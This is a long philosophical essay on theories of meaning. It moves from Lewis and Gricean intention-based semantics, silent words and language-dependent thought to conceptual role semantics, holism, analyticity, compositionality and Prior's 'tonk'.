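We can't define a straight rule as one that can be stated briefly, because some rules take fewer words to state in one language than in another. If a language had a single word for "n barrels up to twenty, and a fire after that", B might be easier to state in it than S. Requiring the rule to be brief in our own language assumes that our words already have meanings, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Lewis saw this circularity and concluded that avoiding it may require accepting the difference between straight and bent as more basic than language, and perhaps as primitive. That is a considerable assumption, though perhaps no worse than those that other parts of philosophy and science need.

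Another objection is that the correct grammar for a language might be the one in its speakers' brains. Schiffer asked what we should say if that turned out to be a "bent" grammar, which differs from the "straight" one only in sentences that nobody uses. Lewis thought that the straight grammar would still be correct, since otherwise a linguist who extrapolates from the sentences people use would be speculating about the hidden workings of the brain. Harris thinks that linguists should be investigating those workings. In his view, what sentences mean in a person's language depends on information that her language system uses to produce and understand them. If he is right, two people could have all the same beliefs and intentions about communication and yet speak languages that differ in sentences neither of them uses.

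Keiser (2021), in *On Meaning Without Use*, doubts that the problem is real. She argues that we have reason to think a public language includes unused sentences only if we assume that it has a unique grammar. She also argues that, on any viable conception of such a grammar, convention determines how it applies to those sentences. So either convention settles what twenty-one pennants mean, or they are not part of the village's language. The second option is easy to accept for pennants but harder for English, because a sentence too long for anyone to read in a lifetime would still seem to have a meaning if its words were combined in the ordinary way.

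Unless Keiser is right, conventions of use are not enough to fix what every sentence means. Lewis can supply what is missing without mentioning meaning, so meaning may still be reducible, but not to intentions and conventions alone. The problem also does not favour theories that explain meaning through some other kind of use, since, as Keiser points out, they all face a version of it.

### Meanings that words already have

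Lepore and Stone hold that a speaker's basic intention presupposes conventions. This fits the case of a traveller who reads a sentence aloud from a phrasebook. She may not know exactly what the sentence means, but she intends to say whatever it means. She could not intend this if the sentence had no meaning until she gave it one.

More ordinary intentions can also rely on meanings that words already have. In *Ways of Using Words*, Viebahn (2020) describes Anne, who gestures towards a book and tells Bert, "You can have that." She intends to let him know that he can have the book. Viebahn argues that she may also intend to do this by encoding her message in those particular words, just as someone may intend to repair a bicycle by replacing the chain. He needs the more specific intention because a speaker may want to get across something very different from what her words stand for, as when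 someone calls a terrible meal delightful. Anne's specific intention could help determine that "that" stands for the book. But she can form it only because she takes "You can have that" to be a suitable sentence for her purpose. So, like Smith's intention when he says "That is heavy", hers does not explain how "that" came to have its role in English.

Devitt has a different objection to such intentions, which is that we can explain reference without them. Suppose Stephen says, "Grice is great." Many philosophers hold that he refers to Grice because he intends to. Devitt replies that an intention to refer involves the concept of reference, which a three-year-old who uses a name probably lacks. In any case, we would still need to know what makes Stephen's intention concern Grice. Devitt's answer is a causal connection that goes back to someone's perception of Grice, perhaps through other people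 from whom Stephen picked up the name. But the same connection would explain why Stephen's thought that Grice is great is about Grice. Since his sentence expresses that thought, the connection would also explain whom he refers to. Appealing to his intention can even mislead us about whom he refers to. If Stephen wrongly believes that Grice wrote *Convention*, which is by Lewis, there is a sense in which he intends to refer to the author of *Convention*, even though he is talking about Grice.

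This is a good reason to drop intentions to refer from the explanation, but not to put language before thought, because Devitt still explains what Stephen means through what Stephen thinks. Lepore and Stone's view threatens priority more directly. But today's speakers could rely on meanings that exist because of what earlier speakers meant and what people now expect of each other. Similarly, a shopper who pays with a banknote relies on a value that the note already has, whatever she intends, but it has that value largely because people expect others to accept it. To refute priority, one would have to show that conventions could not have begun with people who meant things without conventions. The example of Ana and Ben's headlights suggests that at least simple conventions could have begun this way.

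### Words that nobody pronounces

When Smith says "It is raining", he means that it is raining in London, but none of his words names London. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Zoltán Szabó argued that the sentence contains an unpronounced word that stands for the place. Part of their evidence is the sentence "Everywhere I go, it's raining", which can mean that it rains in each place the speaker goes, as if there were a silent "there" at the end. Many linguists think the Spanish sentence "Quiere comer" ("He wants to eat") similarly has a silent subject.

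These silent words cause trouble for a Gricean account of reference that Schiffer proposed and Stephen Neale developed. On this account, a speaker who refers to something with an expression intends, roughly, that the audience recognise some relation between the expression and the thing, and work out partly from this what the speaker is talking about. Smith would therefore need an intention about the silent word in his sentence, but like most people, he doesn't know it exists.

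Neale's difficulty grew out of Schiffer's meaning-intention problem, an argument against some theories of belief reports. According to these theories, someone who says that Ralph believes Fido is a dog refers to a type of way in which Ralph thinks of Fido. Schiffer objected that speakers are not aware of meaning any such thing, which is a reason to deny that they do mean it. The argument can also be used against Griceans.

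Rappaport (2017), in *Is There a Meaning-Intention Problem?*, argues that people can mean something about a thing of which they have no concept. Long before anyone knew that weight varies from planet to planet, people could truly say that a book weighed five pounds, because of its weight on Earth. Similarly, two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, a concept few speakers have. A Gricean could reply that Earth was part of what made the statement about the book true, but not part of what the speakers meant. This seems plausible because, as Rappaport notes, everyone in the community was on the same planet. But the same reply does not work for "Quiere comer". The person who wants to eat varies from one conversation to the next, and a Spanish speaker who uses the sentence certainly means somebody in particular and, if the linguists are right, refers to that person with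 a word he has never heard of.

Neale considered whether speakers might have the required intentions without being aware of them. Harris argues that this cannot be right. Some philosophers deny that silent words exist, yet they can speak Italian, which is full of silent subjects if the linguists are right. If these philosophers unconsciously intended to refer with such words, they would be intending to do something they believe to be impossible. Most other speakers lack the concepts they would need to form the intentions. Rappaport adds that an intention cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning would no longer connect speech with our general ability to act for reasons, as Grice wanted.

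Harris's own solution is to give up the requirement that speakers have intentions about the expressions with which they refer. In his view, only the language system represents silent words. When someone hears "He drinks", her language system gives the rest of her mind partial evidence of what the speaker means. If the speaker is being literal and direct, he means a proposition p that meets this condition:

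∃x (x is male, and p is the proposition that x drinks)

The listener uses what she knows about the speaker and the situation to work out which man the speaker has in mind. The speaker must intend something about a particular man, but he doesn't need an intention about the word "he". Similarly, Smith needs only to intend his friend to believe that it is raining in London.

This saves the Gricean account of speaker meaning but gives up the original account of linguistic meaning. On Harris's view, what "He drinks" means depends on information that is inaccessible to speakers' beliefs and intentions. He accepts that facts about what words mean therefore do not reduce to facts about beliefs and intentions, although they may still depend on facts about psychology. Griceans could try to avoid this by saying only that speakers have some procedure for using each sentence, without saying how the mind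 carries it out. Harris replies that this would not explain how anyone understands a sentence. If he is right, beliefs and intentions are not sufficient for linguistic meaning, and a reduction would also have to explain what gives the representations in the language system their content.

### Thoughts that depend on language

Suppose a novelist with only a hazy idea of the law hopes that she owns the copyright in her book. Her hope concerns copyright, rather than some vaguer right over her work, perhaps partly because she would express it with the word "copyright" and is happy for that word to mean whatever lawyers mean by it. In that case, the content of her hope depends on the meaning of a public word. If the word's meaning also depends on the contents of thoughts like hers, the explanation seems circular.

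Thought can depend on language without making the reduction circular, because language may be only a causal condition for having the thought. For example, language might help children acquire the concept of belief. *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks* describes the psychologist Jill de Villiers's view that children pass false-belief tests because they have mastered the grammar we use to talk about mental states, such as clauses beginning with "that". Perner thinks passing depends instead on the ability to appreciate differences in perspective, although learning a language may help children acquire it. If de Villiers is right, no child has full Gricean intentions until she has learnt a good deal of grammar, but it would not follow that the contents of those intentions consist in what words mean.

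The circle would be more serious if people's thoughts were themselves sentences of a public language such as English. There are at least two ways to deny this. *Three Views of Language* distinguishes explaining belief directly, through properties of a person's internal states, from explaining it through a private language or language of thought. Neither explanation may mention what anything means in a shared language. Either approach would break the circle if it worked, but both require an independent account of content. Even inner speech in English need not create a circle. On Harris's model, inner speech passes a thought through the language system and back again, so the person must already have had some thought, however vague.

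The novelist's case is harder, because the word "copyright" seems to help determine what she hopes. The best reply is that such dependence comes in layers. Her hope depends on how lawyers use "copyright". Their thoughts about copyright may depend on the meanings of simpler words such as "copy" and "permission". Those meanings may depend in turn on thoughts that people could have without words, such as the thought that someone has taken something. The account is not circular as long as each layer depends only on the layers below it.

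Reducing linguistic meaning to intentions requires thoughts to have their content independently of what words publicly mean, and it is far from certain that they always do. Copyright exists partly because statutes and courts use the word "copyright", and a lawyer may defer to their use much as a novelist defers to the lawyer. If nobody understands the word independently of its public meaning, we would have to explain the word and the thoughts together, and the reduction would fail for at least that part of the language. This would not affect the word "rain" if a creature without a language could think that it is raining, but whether it could depends on what gives such a thought its content.

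## The case for explaining content through conceptual role

According to conceptual role semantics, Smith's belief that it is raining gets its content from what tends to cause it, such as the sight of drops on the window, and from what he concludes from it, such as that the washing will get wet. A theory would have to specify which of these connections matter. That is easiest for a word with only a few, such as "and", so supporters of the view usually start there.

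### The rules for "and"

Logicians capture the use of "and" in rules of two kinds. An introduction rule gives the conditions for inferring a sentence that contains the word, and elimination rules give what one may infer from such a sentence:

Introduction: from A together with B, infer "A and B"

Elimination: from "A and B", infer A; from "A and B", infer B

Suppose a pupil believes that the shop is open and that it sells stamps. If she readily concludes "The shop is open and it sells stamps", and just as readily infers each part from the whole, it would be odd to wonder whether she knows what "and" means. If she accepted the whole sentence but saw no reason to think that the shop sells stamps, we would doubt that she understood it. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, make both points and quote Paul Boghossian, who finds it hard to see what meaning conjunction by "and" could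 consist in other than a readiness to make these inferences. The word "cat" might mean what it does because cats regularly cause people to use it, but "and" doesn't stand for anything in the world in this way.

The rules also determine when the sentences are true, provided that they never lead from truth to falsehood. If "A and B" is true, then by the elimination rules A is true and B is true. If A and B are both true, then by the introduction rule "A and B" is true. Therefore:

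"A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.

This is the truth condition that logic textbooks give. The derivation assumes that the rules preserve truth, so it does not explain truth in terms of use. Some rules also fail to give a word a meaning, as philosophers have shown with the invented word "tonk".

A reduction cannot take the notion of inference for granted, because what follows from a thought depends on its content. In a paper in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman describes the relevant inferences partly in terms of dispositions. Someone who accepts P, accepts Q and considers their conjunction is strongly disposed to accept it too, unless she gives up P or Q. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, goes further. He treats thinking as the manipulation of sentence-like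 symbols in the brain. In his example, the symbol "→" in "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL" means "if … then" if, among other things, this sentence and "FELIX IS A CAT" together tend to cause the brain to produce "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". In principle, someone could check for such tendencies without knowing what any of the symbols meant.

People's dispositions do not match the rules exactly. Suppose a traveller is 99 per cent confident of each of the hundred claims in a guidebook. If the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is only about 37 per cent, so she might reasonably accept each claim but not their conjunction. Harman, who credits Scott Soames with noticing the problem, denies that people should accept beliefs purely on the basis of probability. He also stresses that the dispositions are only tendencies, which other considerations can override. That seems enough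 to save the account of "and", since the traveller would still infer a conjunction from its parts in most ordinary cases.

### Ordinary concepts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* extends the approach to "brother". Someone who understands the word is prepared to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". These inferences involve other particular concepts, such as *sibling* and *parent*, which must have roles of their own, whereas the rules for "and" apply to any sentences A and B.

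This kind of dependence need not be circular. Block recalls that in his first physics course he met "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once, and never learnt to define them in words he already knew. He learnt how they related to each other, how some related to familiar terms, and how to get the right numbers when solving problems. Lewis's technique for defining mental states together could in principle define such a group of concepts too.

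Harman thinks that colour concepts, by contrast, get their content mainly from their role in perception, though inference also contributes. For example, we treat greenness as a sign that some fruits are unripe, and we infer that something red all over is not also green. He thinks that inference plays a larger part in concepts of shape and number, and that the concept of "because" may depend entirely on inference.

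It is harder to say what the role of *cat* is. People infer that a cat is an animal, that it can probably purr and that it may scratch the sofa, and it is not obvious which of these inferences matter to the concept. Block points out that if we count only those that seem true by definition, such as the inference to "animal", then "cat" and "dog" will have the same meaning. But if we include purring, someone who doesn't know that cats purr will have a different concept of cats from ours. Moreover, *cat* is a concept of things in the world, unlike *and*. In an encyclopedia entry among the University of Hong Kong excerpts, Block notes that logical words may therefore be a poor model for concepts in general. So even if the account works for "and", that is only weak evidence that it will work for "cat".

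Some whole thoughts also pose a difficulty because they have no obvious role in anyone's life. Harman's example is the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola. He concludes that its content comes from the roles of the concepts in it. Many other supporters of the view start with sentences, because only sentences can be premises or conclusions, and treat a word's role as its contribution to the roles of the sentences that contain it. The two approaches are compatible, because we could find the role of "bathe" from the sentences in which people do use it, and then rely on that role to explain sentences that nobody has used.

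### Field's definition

The American philosopher Hartry Field made the notion of conceptual role more precise in 1977 by defining it in terms of probability. As Block reports the definition, two sentences A and B have the same role for a person when:

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C

Here P(A | C) is how confident the person is of A on the supposition that C is true. For example, suppose that Maya is a cook who has never studied chemistry, and that she finds an unlabelled jar of white powder. She thinks it equally likely that the powder tastes salty and that it doesn't. Her confidence in two sentences about the jar might be as follows:

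| Supposition | "It contains table salt" | "It contains sodium chloride" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The powder tastes salty | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The powder does not taste salty | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Maya starts out equally confident of the two sentences, but tasting the powder would affect her confidence in them differently, so they have different roles for her. For a chemist who is certain that table salt is sodium chloride, the two columns would match, and they would still match if we added a row for any other supposition to which the chemist gives some probability.

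Under this definition, two sentences can have the same role only for someone who is certain that if either is true, so is the other. For example, if C is "It contains table salt", the first column must contain 1, so the second must as well. If we consider only suppositions to which the person gives a probability above zero, this certainty is also sufficient. So if a teacher made Maya certain that table salt is sodium chloride, the two sentences would come to have the same role for her. This is odd, because she seems to have learnt a fact about salt rather than changed what she means. We could avoid this result by also considering suppositions to which she gives zero probability, such as that chemists are wrong about salt.

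Block has other reservations. Field's definition does not mention causes, although Block thinks Field had in mind the effects of new evidence on a person's confidence. Nor does it explain how people think of new hypotheses, which is part of reasoning. It also requires an enormous number of probabilities. Thirty pieces of evidence, each true or false, can combine in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion. Harman used a similar calculation to argue that nobody could reason by keeping track of all the probabilities. Field's definition is therefore best understood as an idealisation. It still shows that sameness of role can be defined without mentioning what the sentences mean, as long as we can say what it is to be confident of a sentence.

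### Versions of the view

Supporters disagree about how far conceptual roles extend. On the narrowest version, only inferences count. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, defends a purely internal version using a computer model called Cassie, which stores information as a network of linked nodes. The meaning of Cassie's node for "round" depends on its place in the network, including its link to the information that round things have curved surfaces. As the network grows, each node comes to mean more.

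Relying only on inference is a problem because many inferences have a mirror image. We infer from "It is hot" that it is not cold, and from "It is cold" that it is not hot, so these inferences do not determine which word means which. It seems relevant that people say "hot" when they touch a stove, and then pull their hands away. Wilfrid Sellars, the American philosopher who did most to put inference at the centre of the theory of meaning, therefore counted moves from perception into language and from language into action as part of a word's role.

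Harman also includes perception and action, but he thinks roles extend to the things people perceive and act on. On his view, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects. Block limits roles to what happens within the body, so he counts the stimulation of Smith's eyes but not the tomato in front of him. Block adds a separate account of reference, which makes his view a two-factor theory. Harman's version has the advantage that a concept's role already involves the things the concept is about. But Harman must then explain which of the many things connected with a concept it refers to, as any theory of reference must.

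Theorists also disagree about whether roles depend on the inferences people actually make or on those they would make. Actual inferences are too few to determine a role. Smith may never have concluded from "It is raining and the bus is late" that the bus is late, but he would if he believed the conjunction and the question came up. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998) includes among the relevant uses the effects a thought would have had in other circumstances. Paul Horwich also appeals to dispositions, but he picks out the basic regularities that explain the rest of a word's use.

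But people are also disposed to make mistakes. After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, many gamblers think tails is more likely next time. If all of a gambler's dispositions counted, this one would help determine what he means by "likely", and he might not be mistaken. Horwich could reply that this disposition does not explain the rest of the gambler's use of the word. Sellars and Robert Brandom would reply that the gambler ought not to make the inference, and that meaning depends on what people ought to infer. On Brandom's account, the content of a claim depends on what would entitle someone to make it, what else she commits herself to by making it, and which other claims are incompatible with it. Someone who says that a cloth is scarlet commits herself to its being red, even if she fails to notice this.

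Dietz describes Field's roles as constraints on which degrees of belief are reasonable, which is closer to Brandom's approach. Block declined to choose between idealised and actual reasoning, understandably, because both options raise problems. If roles consist of dispositions, we need a way to exclude mistakes without already knowing what the person means. If they consist of what people ought to infer, we can easily allow for mistakes, but we need to explain what makes some inferences the ones people ought to make. Meaning could still be reduced if the explanation lay in how people correct and sanction each other, described without mentioning what they mean. But this would reduce meaning to causal role alone only if such norms could themselves be explained causally.

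### Arguments for conceptual role

Block argues for conceptual role semantics by asking what a theory of meaning useful to psychology should explain. He lists eight things:

1. how meaning is related to reference and truth;
2. what makes meaningful expressions meaningful;
3. why the same marks can mean different things in different systems;
4. how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words;
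5. how meaning is related to the mind or brain;
6. how the meaning of thoughts, which nobody has to read, is related to the meaning of words on a page;
7. how an expression's meaning is connected with knowing, learning and using it;
8. why some aspects of meaning matter more for reference and others for explaining behaviour.

Block admits he chose the list to favor his theory, so it is not a neutral test. But any complete theory of meaning should explain most of the items on it, and some of his explanations are attractive. For example, "trailer" has different meanings in British and American English because speakers use it differently. Block also imagines two machines that receive the string "CDAOTG". One reads only the odd-numbered letters and finds "CAT", while the other reads only the even-numbered ones and finds "DOG". Which word the string contains depends on how the machine processes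 it, and Block thinks meaning depends on the system in a similar way.

His explanation of why "cat" has a meaning and "glurg" does not is less satisfying. He says that only "cat" has an "appropriate" conceptual role. He needs the qualification because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people also use "um" and "abracadabra", which mean nothing. But until we know what makes a role appropriate, he has told us only to look for the explanation in a word's role.

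The argument from learning is stronger. Jerry Fodor argued that we learn a word by forming and testing hypotheses about what it means. To form the right hypothesis about "chase", a child would need to have the concept already. Since most words cannot be defined in simpler terms, Fodor concluded that most of our concepts are innate. It is hard to believe that the concepts of a zipper and an enzyme are innate. Block replies that children can learn how to use a word in thinking without first having another word, even a mental one, that means the same. His own experience of learning physics seems to fit this. His reply shows how Fodor's conclusion could be false, though, as he acknowledges, it does not show that children actually learn words this way.

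Conceptual roles would also explain why a rational person can treat two terms differently even when they refer to the same things, as "cordate" and "renate" do. For example, Maya could accept that table salt dissolves in water but doubt that sodium chloride does. On a conceptual role theory, the terms differ in meaning for her because she connects them with different beliefs and experiences.

Block contrasts the belief he would express by saying "I am in danger of being run over" with the one he would express by saying "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". Both sentences concern the same man and the same danger, but if Block had forgotten who he was, the second belief might not make him jump out of the way. So to explain what people do, we need to know how they think of things as well as which things they are thinking about. This is good evidence that psychological explanations need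 conceptual role, but weaker evidence that role determines content, since someone could say that Block had two ways of believing a single content.

Another argument is that understanding a word requires more than responding reliably to what it describes. A thermostat switches the heating off when a room gets hot, but it does not understand the word "hot". According to the argument, the difference is that someone who understands the word also knows that hot things are not cold, can burn people and usually cool down if left alone. But someone who explains content through causes could accept this. She could say that a person must make such inferences to have a concept at all, but that the concept's causes make it a concept of heat. The argument therefore refutes only the view that reliable responses are sufficient for understanding.

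Finally, the theory would explain why we can take someone to be only so irrational. Suppose a visitor seems to say that it is raining and cold but denies that it is raining, and does the same with every other sentence of this form. We would probably conclude that the word we had translated as "and" meant something else. Block suggests that this is because we find someone's beliefs intelligible only if her thoughts have roles close enough to those of ours. An opponent could reply that we just work out what people mean by assuming that most of them are rational. But for "and", at least, it is hard to say what the visitor would be getting wrong if none of her inferences fitted our rules.

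### Conceptual role and communicative intentions

Intention-based semantics must still explain why Smith's intention is about rain when he says "It is raining". Conceptual role might explain this through the connections between his concept of rain and his perceptions, beliefs and plans, such as his tendency to apply the concept when he sees drops on the window. A different part of his state's role makes it an intention rather than a belief. The state leads him to speak, to repeat himself if his friend does not hear, and to stop if she says she already knows.

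Brian Loar combined the two programmes by explaining mental states through their functional roles and words through mental states. This avoids circularity because the roles that determine the contents of thoughts need not include the use of words to communicate. Harman likewise distinguishes using symbols to calculate, as when someone adds up a column of figures, from using them to tell someone the result. He thinks that the content of thoughts depends on uses like calculation, and that thinking is not a way of communicating with oneself.

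Not every version of conceptual role semantics could be used in this way. Sellars held that people can have thoughts that are at all sophisticated only after learning a public language. If so, the combined explanation would be circular. Loar needed roles that do not depend on a public language, and it is unclear whether the novelist's hope that she owns her copyright has such a role.

Block agrees with Loar that functional roles are the source of meaning, but doubts that communicative intentions are needed. If we think in an internal language, its symbols cannot get their meaning from intentions to communicate. People who memorise the letters UEKNMG and then have to say whether E is among them seem to run through the whole list, even though E comes second. They are unlikely to intend to do this, let alone to intend to communicate anything by it. Loar would accept a conceptual role theory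 for such an internal language, but would keep a Gricean theory for English. Block thinks it simpler to use conceptual role for both. He compares English words to the digits on a calculator that works in binary. The machine converts 3 and 4 into 11 and 100, adds them to get 111, and displays 7. If we ignore the conversion, the ordinary digits have the same role as the binary ones. Similarly, a person's word "cat" could have the same role as the mental symbol her brain pairs it with.

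This is a serious alternative to the Gricean account of what a word means for one person. But Block says he is not offering a theory of English as a shared language. Someone can use a word with one role in her own thinking and still be wrong about what it means in English, as Humpty Dumpty was about "glory". To explain her mistake, we also need to consider other speakers, and Loar could reply that this part of the explanation depends on intentions and conventions.

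## Which causal connections would fix content

Smith's belief that it is raining has many causes and effects. He might have formed it because a colleague came in with a wet coat, or because he misheard the radio. It makes him take an umbrella, and it may also remind him of a holiday in Wales. If causal role gives the belief its content, we need to know which of these connections matter, and how the ones that matter make it a belief about rain. We can call these two questions the causal-role problem, though philosophers usually discuss them under other names. As in any reduction, the answers must avoid semantic terms. Lepore (1998) notes that different versions of conceptual role semantics select different connections. We have to select the connections first, because we cannot ask how a role determines reference until we know what belongs to the role.

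### If every connection counts

Suppose Priya and Tom agree about everything except whales, which Priya thinks are mammals and Tom thinks are fish. Priya makes these inferences, among many others:

- from "x is a whale", infer "x is a mammal"
- from "x is a mammal", infer "x drank milk when it was young"
- from "x is butter", infer "x was made from milk"

Tom makes all of these inferences except the one from "whale" to "mammal". "Whale" therefore has a different role for Tom than for Priya. So does "mammal", since Priya sometimes infers it from "whale" and Tom never does. "Milk" must differ too, because Tom's inference about milk starts from a sentence containing "mammal", which means something different when he uses it, so he and Priya are not making the same inference. The same must be true of "butter" and every other word that some chain of inferences connects to these, which is probably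 every word they know.

Lewis's technique for defining terms together also gives every term in Tom's theory a different definition from Priya's if their theories differ in a single clause.

This is an extreme form of holism, the view that the meaning of one expression depends on its links to all or most others. If it is true, Tom does not contradict Priya when he says that whales are fish, because none of his words means what hers do. He also can't simply change his mind about whales, because doing so would change the meanings of all his words. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems to follow that people cannot communicate and that nobody's words keep their meanings for long.

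Jerry Fodor thought that conceptual role semantics could not avoid holism. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, explains that Fodor distinguished holism from atomism, the view that someone could have only one belief, and anatomism, the view that having any belief requires having some others. Fodor held that anatomism leads inevitably to holism, but this does not follow from anatomism alone. Being a sibling, for instance, requires that someone else exist, but it does not matter who. Fodor also needs the premise that there is no principled way to select the beliefs that matter.

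Fodor's own solution was atomism, the view that a concept's content is just what it refers to, which depends on its causal connections with things in the world, and that inferences contribute nothing. To explain cases like Maya's, in which someone treats two terms for the same thing differently, he said that the mind can have two labels with the same content. But the puzzle also arises with a single name. In Saul Kripke's example, someone hears of a pianist and a politician, both called Paderewski, and does not realise that they are the same man. Fodor would have to say that this person has two hidden labels. Bilgrami objects that our only reason to say so is the way the person reasons, so the inferences are what distinguish the labels.

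### Inferences valid by meaning alone

If only some inferences help fix a word's meaning, the obvious candidates are those valid because of what the words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), philosophers have traditionally called a sentence analytic if its truth depends only on the meanings of its words and how they combine, as with "Ophthalmologists are doctors". "Ophthalmologists are rich" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on how much ophthalmologists earn. If "Whales are mammals" is synthetic, Priya and Tom can mean the same by "whale" and disagree about the facts.

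A reduction cannot use this definition, because it mentions meaning, so the reduction would have to pick out the same inferences in some other way. Quine doubted that any such inferences exist. He argued that people could give up any statement in response to enough evidence, so no statement is true by meaning alone. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and "Atoms cannot be divided" once looked like a candidate for an analytic truth. Physicists then divided atoms and kept the word. We could say that they discovered something surprising about atoms, or that they changed what "atom" means, and Quine would deny that any fact determines which description is correct.

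Boghossian, in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, quotes Fodor and Lepore's conclusion that if Quine is right about the distinction, conceptual role semantics is false.

In *Analyticity Reconsidered* (1996) and later papers, Boghossian separates two notions of analyticity that philosophers had treated as one, and he thinks Quine was right about only the first. A sentence is metaphysically analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, and Boghossian agrees with Quine that no sentence is. Even "All bachelors are unmarried" is true partly because all unmarried men are unmarried. A sentence is epistemically analytic if someone can justifiably believe it just by understanding it, and Boghossian thinks some sentences are.

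He also argues that Quine's doubts prove too much. If we replace "bachelors" with the synonym "unmarried men", "All bachelors are unmarried men" becomes "All unmarried men are unmarried men", which is a truth of logic. So if there is no fact about whether the original sentence is analytic, there is no fact about whether the two expressions are synonyms. It is then hard to see how there could be facts about what either means. Quine accepted much of this, but few others do. *Meaning Realism and the Rejection of Analyticity* replies that one can reject analyticity and still believe in facts about meaning, without becoming a holist.

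Even if Boghossian is right, his argument does not tell us how to select inferences. It shows that anyone who believes in synonyms should accept that some sentences are analytic, but "bachelor" and "unmarried man" could be synonyms for reasons that have nothing to do with inference. The epistemic notion of analyticity does not help a reduction either, because it is defined in terms of understanding a sentence. The best hope is to select inferences by some non-semantic feature. Horwich's test, for example, is whether a regularity in the use of a word explains the rest of its use. This test is easy to apply to "and" but harder to apply to "whale", because the explanatory regularity might be an inference, a way of recognising whales, or a habit of using the word as other people do.

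### Similar meanings

Harman and Block suggest that even if holism implies that people never mean exactly the same thing by a word, their meanings are usually similar enough for them to understand each other. Priya and Tom both infer that whales swim, breathe, grow very large and live in the sea, so they come close to sharing a concept.

Fodor and Lepore objected that we cannot count shared inferences unless some meanings are already identical. To say that Priya and Tom both infer "x swims" from "x is a whale", we have to assume that "swims" means the same to both. If its meanings for them are only similar, we have to explain what makes them similar, and the same problem arises with another word.

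A defender of similarity could start from connections that we can identify without mentioning meaning. For example, a certain pattern of light on the eye tends to make both Priya and Tom produce the word "whale", and certain words tend to make both of them turn their heads. With enough of these fixed points, we could compare the shapes of their networks, as we might match two unlabelled railway maps after recognising a few stations. This seems to meet the objection for words closely tied to perception and action, though the objection would be harder to meet for a word like "inflation".

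Another difficulty concerns truth. If what Tom and Priya mean by "whale" is similar but not identical, the word could be true of slightly different things for each of them, and what he says could be true while what she hears is false. We would need to explain why such small differences rarely matter, and it is not obvious how inference alone could explain this.

### The argument from compositionality

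People can understand sentences that they have never met before, and anyone who understands "The dog chased the cat" also understands "The cat chased the dog". The usual explanation is that meaning is compositional, so that a limited vocabulary and some rules of grammar are enough. In Fodor and Lepore's *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, this becomes an argument against conceptual role semantics. We can reconstruct it as follows:

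1. The meanings of the words in a phrase, together with the way they combine, determine the meaning of the phrase.
2. According to conceptual role semantics, the meaning of every expression, whether a word or a phrase, is its conceptual role.
3. An expression's conceptual role includes every inference that people are disposed to make with it.
4. The roles of the words in a phrase, together with the way they combine, do not determine every inference that people are disposed to make with the phrase.
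5. So, by 3 and 4, the roles of the words do not determine the role of the phrase.
6. So, by 1, 2 and 5, conceptual role semantics is false.

Premise 4 is supported by the fact that someone might think brown cows are dangerous without thinking that brown things in general or cows in general are dangerous. She infers danger from "brown cow" because of a belief about brown cows, not because of how she uses "brown" and "cow" separately.

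Most defenders deny premise 3. They hold that only some inferences fix meaning and that the inference to danger is not one of them. Whether this reply works depends on whether we can say which inferences do fix meaning, which is the problem of selection.

A holist can deny premise 4 by including the inference about brown cows in the role of "cow". The roles of the words then determine the role of the phrase, but only because the role of "cow" already includes what to infer from the phrase. This makes it hard to explain how anyone understands a new phrase, since knowing the role of "cow" would require knowing what to infer from every phrase that contains it.

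Robert Brandom rejects premise 1. He thinks speakers could work out the meanings of complicated sentences from the meanings of simpler sentences taken together, even if the parts of each sentence did not determine its meaning on their own. That would explain how people understand new sentences, but it again makes meaning depend on a large part of the language.

Horwich denies premise 2. He thinks "brown cow" means what it does simply because it consists of words with certain meanings, combined in a certain way, so only the words need roles of their own. Harman treats the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola in much the same way, and this seems to be the best reply. If it succeeds, the argument from compositionality gives no additional reason to reject conceptual role semantics, but Horwich still has to say which inferences matter for "brown" and for "cow".

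### Rules that give no meaning

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that not every set of rules gives a word a meaning. He invented the word "tonk", with these rules:

Introduction: from A, infer "A tonk B"

Elimination: from "A tonk B", infer B

The rules for "tonk" let us infer "The shop is open tonk the moon is made of cheese" from "The shop is open", and then infer that the moon is made of cheese. Anyone who adopted "tonk" could infer anything from anything. Prior concluded that a word must have a meaning before we can tell which inferences it allows. If so, those inferences cannot give the word its meaning.

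Nuel Belnap replied that rules give a word a meaning only if adding them to a language is conservative. The new rules must not let us derive a sentence that lacks the new word from other sentences that lack it, unless we already could. "Tonk" fails this test. "And" passes because we can derive from "A and B" only what we needed to derive it. The test refers only to derivations, not meanings, so a reduction can use it. It would also help Block say what makes a conceptual role "appropriate".

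The test may be too strict, though. Take a language whose only logical word is "if", with the usual rules for supposing something and seeing what follows. Those rules do not allow us to derive this sentence:

If (if (if A, then B), then A), then A

If we add the ordinary rules for "not", we can derive it, although it does not contain "not". By Belnap's test, then, "not" has no meaning in that language. Some philosophers conclude that the ordinary rules for "not" are faulty, while others would rather give up the test. The test could at most exclude some roles altogether. It does not determine which of the many things people infer about whales belong to the role of "whale".

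### People who reject the essential inference

Timothy Williamson has argued that no particular inference is necessary for understanding a word. One of his examples is "Boche", an old insult for Germans. Michael Dummett had suggested that its meaning consists in two rules, one for inferring "x is Boche" from "x is German" and another for inferring "x is cruel" from "x is Boche". Most of us would never reason like this, but we understand the insult. A defender of Dummett's account could reply that the word gets its meaning from the bigots who do reason like this, and that the rest of us understand it because we know how they use it.

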